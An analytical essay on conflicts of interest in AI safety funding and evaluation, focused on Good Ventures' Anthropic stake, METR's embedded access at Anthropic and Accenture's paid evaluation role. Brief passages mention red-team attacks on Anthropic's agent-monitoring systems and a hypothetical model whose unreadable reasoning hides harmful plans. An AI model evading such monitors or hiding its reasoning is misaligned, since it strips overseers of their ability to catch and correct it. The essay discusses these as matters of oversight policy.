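Campaigners for a pause think AI money has distorted the safety movement in the opposite direction. They say donors with ties to Anthropic fund research and advocacy for moderate rules, while groups that want AI companies to halt development have trouble raising money. Coefficient does not fund Elmore's PauseAI US. By early 2025 Good Ventures had also stopped funding several kinds of work, including the work of some organisations close to the online rationalist community. One of these was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which now campaigns for a halt.

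The Center for AI Policy is another example. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* describes the model legislation it drafted, which included criminal penalties, monitoring of AI hardware and emergency powers for the government. These terms were much harsher than any AI company had proposed. In 2025 the group ran short of money, and its director, Jason Green-Lowe, complained that AI safety funders favoured research over advocacy.

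A financial bias towards Anthropic would produce that pattern, because a long pause would threaten the company's revenue, whereas technical research helps it make better products. But funders could have other reasons, and many believe that a pause is impossible or would let China take the lead. Good Ventures had also dropped many Republican-leaning think tanks and foreign policy groups outside the United States, which Anthropic had no obvious reason to oppose.

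The legal limits on foundations explain only part of the gap. A foundation can't earmark a grant for lobbying, but it can give general support to a charity that does some lobbying. Funders may also avoid controversial groups because they expect attacks like those of 2026. If so, people who accuse donors of paying groups to spread alarm about AI are making it harder for groups that want a pause to raise money.

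The largest exception is the Future of Life Institute, which followed its 2023 pause letter with a call for a ban on superintelligence. It had the money because Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it about $665 million. Campaigners can't count on another gift that size from someone outside the AI industry.

Support for a ban has also grown without Coefficient's help. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, became convinced of the danger by reading a book by MIRI's leaders, according to Mowshowitz. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed outlawing superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by insisting that a ban was necessary, and that safety experts complained that the essay's proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances.

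Both charges could be partly true. Someone who wanted to protect the value of Anthropic's shares would favor rules strict enough to burden weaker rivals but too mild to stop Anthropic. The company's public positions mostly match that preference, since it supports SB 53 and RAISE and rejects a halt. They are also consistent with a sincere belief that careful companies should keep building under supervision. Its support for full legal liability fits sincere belief better than financial self-interest, and its support for export controls fits both.

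Moskovitz and Tuna could answer the campaigners without changing Good Ventures' policy. The legal limits on the foundation don't apply to their personal money, so they could use it to pay for lobbying and election campaigns if they thought a pause deserved fair consideration.

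## Safeguards, and the case of METR inside Anthropic

Someone with a conflict of interest can disclose it, stay out of the decision, or give up the interest that causes it. Institutions can also change who pays for a judgement, or punish people who judge dishonestly. All these safeguards have drawbacks, and most remove only part of a conflict.

### What each safeguard removes and what it costs

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, accepts donations from AI companies' employees and publishes the share of its revenue that comes from them. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. Readers of its work on Claude can take that into account. But with disclosure alone, the same reviewer still does the work and keeps the money, and readers can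 only guess how much to discount the findings.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make its effects worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose their incentive, and the estimators did not correct enough for the exaggeration.

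Recusal removes people from a decision without requiring them to give up the conflicting interest. The FRC, Britain's audit regulator, asks its staff to declare direct shareholdings above £5,000 in companies it oversees, and to stay out of projects where they could benefit from what they learn. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, describes a milder rule that American heart specialists use when writing treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

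Recusal excludes people with expertise, which is a serious loss in a small field where many of the best-informed people have worked at an AI company or have friends at one. It also fails when a whole institution has the conflict. If a foundation owns Anthropic shares, all its trustees share the conflict, so none of them can hand the decision to a colleague without one.

A donor who sells her shares no longer gains when the price rises, but she still has the same friends and opinions. Selling can also mean losing a lot of money for charity. On the lower estimate of the Moskovitz and Tuna stake, a sale at $500 million in 2025 would have cost charity about $2.1 billion by May 2026, enough to save about 380,000 lives at GiveWell's average cost per life saved with malaria nets. Nobody could have known in advance that the shares would rise rather than fall.

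AI companies could avoid giving the staff who judge a model's safety a stake in the company by paying them in cash instead of shares. Those jobs would then be less attractive than jobs making models more capable, unless the cash kept up with the share price.

An evaluator can refuse money from people connected to the companies it reviews. Transluce would have lost 38% of its 2025 revenue if it had refused donations from both companies' employees. The evaluator also has to decide which connections are too close. A rule that bars only employees' donations still allows donations from investors, who may own far more shares.

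Having many funders makes each one less powerful. An organisation with ten equal funders risks only a tenth of its funding by offending one, but if seven of the ten own Anthropic shares, a single harsh report about the company could annoy all seven. The number of funders therefore matters less than whether their interests differ. Raising money from many donors also takes time away from research.

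A levy breaks the link between the company that pays and the reviewer who is paid. Developers would pay into a common fund, and somebody else would assign the reviewers, as in the Gujarat audit trial. A levy of 0.4% on Anthropic's revenue in the year before its listing would have raised about $148 million. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites Germany's TÜV inspection bodies as a precedent. After a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The danger is that the companies will control the fund and choose reviewers who go easy on all of them.

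Governments can pay for testing instead. The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, already test Anthropic's protections against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Public testers don't depend on AI companies for business, but an administration that wants faster AI could cut their budgets or steer them towards harmless subjects. Public salaries also make it hard to hire people AI companies want.

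Legal duties can deter dishonesty without changing who pays whom. Companies pay the accountants who audit them. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was also earning millions from Enron in consulting fees and, as Koivula and Tlaie recount, ignored signs of fraud. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also created a regulator for auditors, funded by a levy on listed companies.

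Such duties need agreed standards, which AI evaluators don't have yet, so that a court can tell a careless audit from a careful one that missed a problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much from tests beyond the settings in which researchers run them. The threat of lawsuits could also drive small nonprofits out of the work or lead them to write reports too cautious to be useful.

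### What Anthropic and METR agreed

METR has become the main test of these safeguards in AI. Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, started it in 2022 within the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR became a separate organisation in 2023.

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and named METR as an example. These evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. Protos reported that Anthropic and METR announced an eight-week agreement that month. Anthropic set out fuller terms on 15 October.

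Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly question a removal as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

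These terms are much better than METR's earlier ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied several developers and could disclose only the non-public information that those companies approved. Days before the October announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Less favoured evaluators still face such control. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's permission to publish.

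The ban on architecture could hide something important, such as a new design that let a model reason in a form people could not read. METR would want to know about such a design, because reading a model's reasoning is one way to catch it planning something harmful. METR could still report that Anthropic had withheld information, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

Much also depends on whether employees talk freely. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. Such openness can be fragile. OpenAI fired three employees that autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated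 with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

Accounts of the October terms do not specify how long the arrangement lasts or who can end it. No law requires Anthropic to keep METR, and the White House accord that Anthropic signed in September is voluntary. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take back, and that METR's staff know they could lose their access if they "don't play nice". This is probably right legally. Removing METR would still embarrass Anthropic, since Amodei has staked some of his credibility on outside evaluation and METR could tell the public what had happened, but a company with something terrible to hide might accept the embarrassment.

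### Whether METR depends on Anthropic shares

Kevin Bass (2026) claims that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", because Good Ventures holds Anthropic shares and supplies most of the money for the network that supports METR. He argues that if Anthropic failed, many of METR's funders would fail with it, so METR can't harm the company without risking its own funding.

The payroll claim is false as stated. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, and it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Bass's better argument is that AI-derived money reaches METR indirectly, but whether that is true depends on who METR's donors are.

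METR's published list of funders includes the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at TED, which gave METR its first large grant. It also includes the Pew and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences, Britain's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also earns a small amount from a technical contract with the European AI Office. The list doesn't include Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures, though it gives no amounts and ends with "many others".

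Coefficient's money has nevertheless reached METR by other routes. Coefficient earlier funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Gyges reports that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND that Coefficient had funded. He suspects Coefficient always meant the money for METR, but admits he can't prove it.

METR also receives money from pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and by Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform. METR doesn't name the donors to those funds, so outsiders can't rule out Coefficient. The public record supports indirect funding through RAND, but not Bass's portrayal of METR as an evaluator that depends on Good Ventures to survive.

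The amounts also count against him. On 14 August 2026 METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. If the RAND money is part of that total, it makes up about 14%. At May 2026 values, Anthropic shares were between 11% and 27% of the money Moskovitz and Tuna had available to give. If those shares became worthless and the couple cut all their grants in proportion, a $10 million grant would shrink by between $1.1 million and $2.7 million, which is less than 4% of what METR raised in those six months.

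Bass also claims that the shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. This is true only if they are worth the upper estimate of $7.7 billion and the foundation's reported $10.1 billion in assets already includes them at that value. If the $10.1 billion excludes them, they make up at most 43% of the combined total, and about 20% on the lower estimate.

Bass's argument about Moskovitz leaves out a closer link to Anthropic. METR accepts money recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn backs. Tallinn invested in Anthropic himself, whereas Moskovitz and Tuna have given up any personal profit from their stake. METR's list doesn't show how much came through his fund. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1, the standard evaluators wrote for themselves in 2026, also lets their donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

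METR has tightened its rules on donations from AI company employees. In 2025 it was open to gifts from those who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding. Now it can't accept donations made "by or at the direction of" frontier AI companies' employees, according to METR's *Why donate?*. This closes off a large source of money just as Anthropic's staff are becoming rich.

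The rule still has two gaps. An Anthropic engineer can't give METR $1,000, but an early investor with a fortune in Anthropic shares can give it millions. An engineer could also donate to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR, and the wording may not cover that gift because she didn't direct it. METR could close both gaps by asking large donors and pooled funds to declare how much of their money comes from AI shares. Some donors would refuse, but METR could do without them more easily than most charities could.

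Free access to models is harder to give up. Gyges notes that METR accepts free tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and argues that taking millions of dollars' worth of them is hardly different from taking cash. METR could probably afford to buy many of these tokens now, but it can't buy early access to a model that Anthropic hasn't released. Control over that access gives Anthropic far more influence than any discount would.

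The New York Post's report on effective altruists in newsrooms is relevant to the half of Bass's theory about who pays for alarm over AI, but it can't show that METR treats Anthropic gently.

METR's own work allows a rough check on that. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In October a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks doing much the same at OpenAI. METR reports that the projects found several new weaknesses at Anthropic and "a number of" new weaknesses at OpenAI. If METR were protecting Anthropic, it could easily have reported a cleaner result there. Two projects can't rule out a smaller bias, particularly since the systems and teams were different.

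### Friends, job offers and a small staff

Gyges puts more weight on personal ties than on money. He quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI companies' employees, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges thinks the same standard might require METR to stop reviewing Anthropic altogether.

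He overstates how close METR is to the Amodei family. He imagines an auditor who once lived with the client and had an executive married to the client's sister. The marriage is presumably Karnofsky's, but he has never run METR. The house is presumably the one Karnofsky and Dario Amodei shared with Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. That is a real connection to METR's early history, though Barnes has led METR's work since the beginning. The admission about current staff is more worrying, because those staff may be writing the reviews.

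METR's conflict-of-interest policy, quoted in Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), includes a sensible test for such cases. It asks staff to write down every potential conflict, imagine publishing it in full, and consider whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest.

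One case shows the policy's limits. On 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's listing, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bak-Coleman found in METR's disclosures that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The question on the AEF-1 checklist is only whether an evaluator works for the company at the time of the evaluation, so METR could truthfully answer no.

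METR deserves credit for disclosing the talks, but disclosure was not enough. Someone who hopes to join Anthropic has a reason to avoid offending it, perhaps a stronger one than a donor with a small part of his fortune in its shares. Most reasonable outsiders would trust the assessment less for that reason. METR could have moved that person to other work until the talks ended, even if this delayed the report.

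Other professions have firmer rules about conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman notes that the science journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before working for a bank they examined. METR would lose some recruits if it required a similar wait, since many people move between evaluators and AI companies. It already competes for staff with companies that pay much more.

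METR's size is also a fair objection. It has only about 35 employees, and the six inside Anthropic can't notice most of what happens in a company of 5,300. METR doesn't try to cover the whole company. Its two autumn reviews each covered one section of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and the other on AI that automates research, and six people can do useful work on questions that narrow.

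Hiring now limits METR's growth more than money does. The new commitments amount to about $2 million per employee, though they may cover several years. Barnes has said METR still struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard. Stricter rules on friendships and past jobs would make the shortage worse, so METR faces a choice between independence and size.

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces a statement in which METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and that it had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. METR's early work consisted of informal pilots. The arrangement at Anthropic goes much further, but METR's caution about its earlier role is a reason not to treat six researchers as a replacement for a regulator.

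### Accenture, which Anthropic pays

Before it announced METR, Anthropic named another embedded evaluator on 18 September, Accenture, a large consulting firm with an AI business called Faculty. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture will attack new models to find weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. Anthropic will pay for the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

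Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but said that neither exists yet. That is a weak excuse for a company of its size. It could have asked OpenAI and Google DeepMind to help set up a fund and let outsiders choose the evaluators. The developers have already paid into the AI Safety Fund together, though that fund is far too small for this purpose. METR's donors also raised $71 million in six months without asking Anthropic for anything.

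Accenture's conflict of interest goes beyond the payment. It is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If its evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, they would be criticising a product their own firm relies on and embarrassing the managers who chose it. They might also damage a partnership in which Accenture is investing $1 billion of its own. Accenture's position is closer to Arthur Andersen's at Enron than to METR's at Anthropic, because Accenture has other business with the company it reviews.

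The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, published the open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) on the same day as the Accenture announcement. More than 100 people signed it, including one who works at METR. The letter's first condition is that an embedded evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer. Accenture does not meet this condition, but METR does unless free tokens count as business.

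Anthropic's own standard also appears inconsistent. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives owning the developer's shares and receiving its funding as examples of what an independent evaluator must avoid, but it also names Accenture among the evaluators Anthropic is in contact with.

Accenture does have advantages. It can assign far more people than METR, and many of them know how large companies use AI and how attackers break into their systems. It also depends less on Anthropic than a small evaluator would. Spread evenly, $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But the careers of the managers who run the evaluation may depend heavily on that contract.

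Accenture could sensibly be one of several contractors that help Anthropic find faults before release. A company has good reason to pay for this help, since it suffers if the faults reach customers. The payment is a much greater concern when Anthropic cites Accenture's work to reassure the public. For that purpose, METR's reports deserve more trust, even though METR has fewer people.

### Auditors and bank supervisors as the standard

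According to UA.News, Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. METR resembles them mainly in working from the company's offices and seeing its internal records. A bank can't choose its supervisor, refuse it information or make it leave, and the supervisor can order the bank to change its practices. Gyges adds that supervisors send people to prison, though that requires a prosecutor and a court.

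The table compares both evaluators with an auditor and a bank supervisor in the United States.

| Safeguard | METR | Accenture | Auditor of a listed company | Bank supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Names many funders, without amounts; discloses staff conflicts | Anthropic announced that it pays | The company publishes the audit fee | Staff declare their finances to the agency |
| Recusal | Own policy, but one reviewer was in job talks | No rule reported | Law disqualifies conflicted auditors | Law disqualifies conflicted examiners |
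| No shares in the company | Anthropic's criteria for evaluators | Anthropic's criteria for evaluators | Required of the audit team | Required of examiners |
| Refusing the company's money | Yes, apart from free model access | No | No | No, but the bank can't withhold it |
| Many funders | Yes, though some own AI shares | Many other clients | Many other clients | Many banks |
| Pooled or public money | Some, from Britain and the EU | No | Only for the auditors' regulator | Yes, mostly compulsory fees |
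| Legal duties or powers | None specific to the role | Its contract | Lawsuits, fines and bans for bad audits | Power to see records and order changes |
| Freedom to publish | Yes, with narrow redactions | More limited than METR's | A formal opinion every year | Most findings stay secret |
| Protection from dismissal | None reported | None reported | The company must give public notice | The bank has no say |

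METR is more financially independent than a financial auditor, which depends on fees from the companies it audits. It is also more open than a bank supervisor, which keeps most of its findings confidential. It is weaker than both where a safeguard depends on law. Accenture shares the auditor's main weakness, being paid by the client, but lacks the legal duties that Congress strengthened after Enron to control that weakness.

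Government powers don't guarantee independence either. In 2012 Carmen Segarra, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She alleged that the New York Fed fired her for refusing to change that finding. The New York Fed denied it, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. People who spend years in a company's offices can come to see its problems as its managers do, even if someone else pays them. METR could reduce this risk by regularly replacing its six people at Anthropic, though each newcomer would need months to learn how the company works.

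In its letter, the forum asks for several protections that accounts of METR's agreement don't mention. It wants a time limit on redactions and direct contact with the company's board, so that evaluators can bypass the managers they are reviewing. It also wants protection from lawsuits and other retaliation, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. METR's donors already provide some of that funding, but only Anthropic or a new law can provide the other protections.

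Some improvements would not require Congress to act. Anthropic still chooses its own evaluators, which gives every candidate a reason to seem agreeable. At a listed company, a board committee picks the auditor so that managers can't pick a friendly one. Anthropic could similarly let its Long-Term Benefit Trust choose the evaluators, since the trustees are not supposed to gain when the shares rise.

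Anthropic could also make METR harder to remove. A listed American company that drops its financial auditor has four business days to announce it, and must report any recent disagreements with the auditor. Anthropic has had to follow that rule since November. It could promise to treat METR the same way, and let METR publish its own account of any dispute. The promise would hardly constrain the company unless it wanted to remove METR for a reason it could not defend in public.
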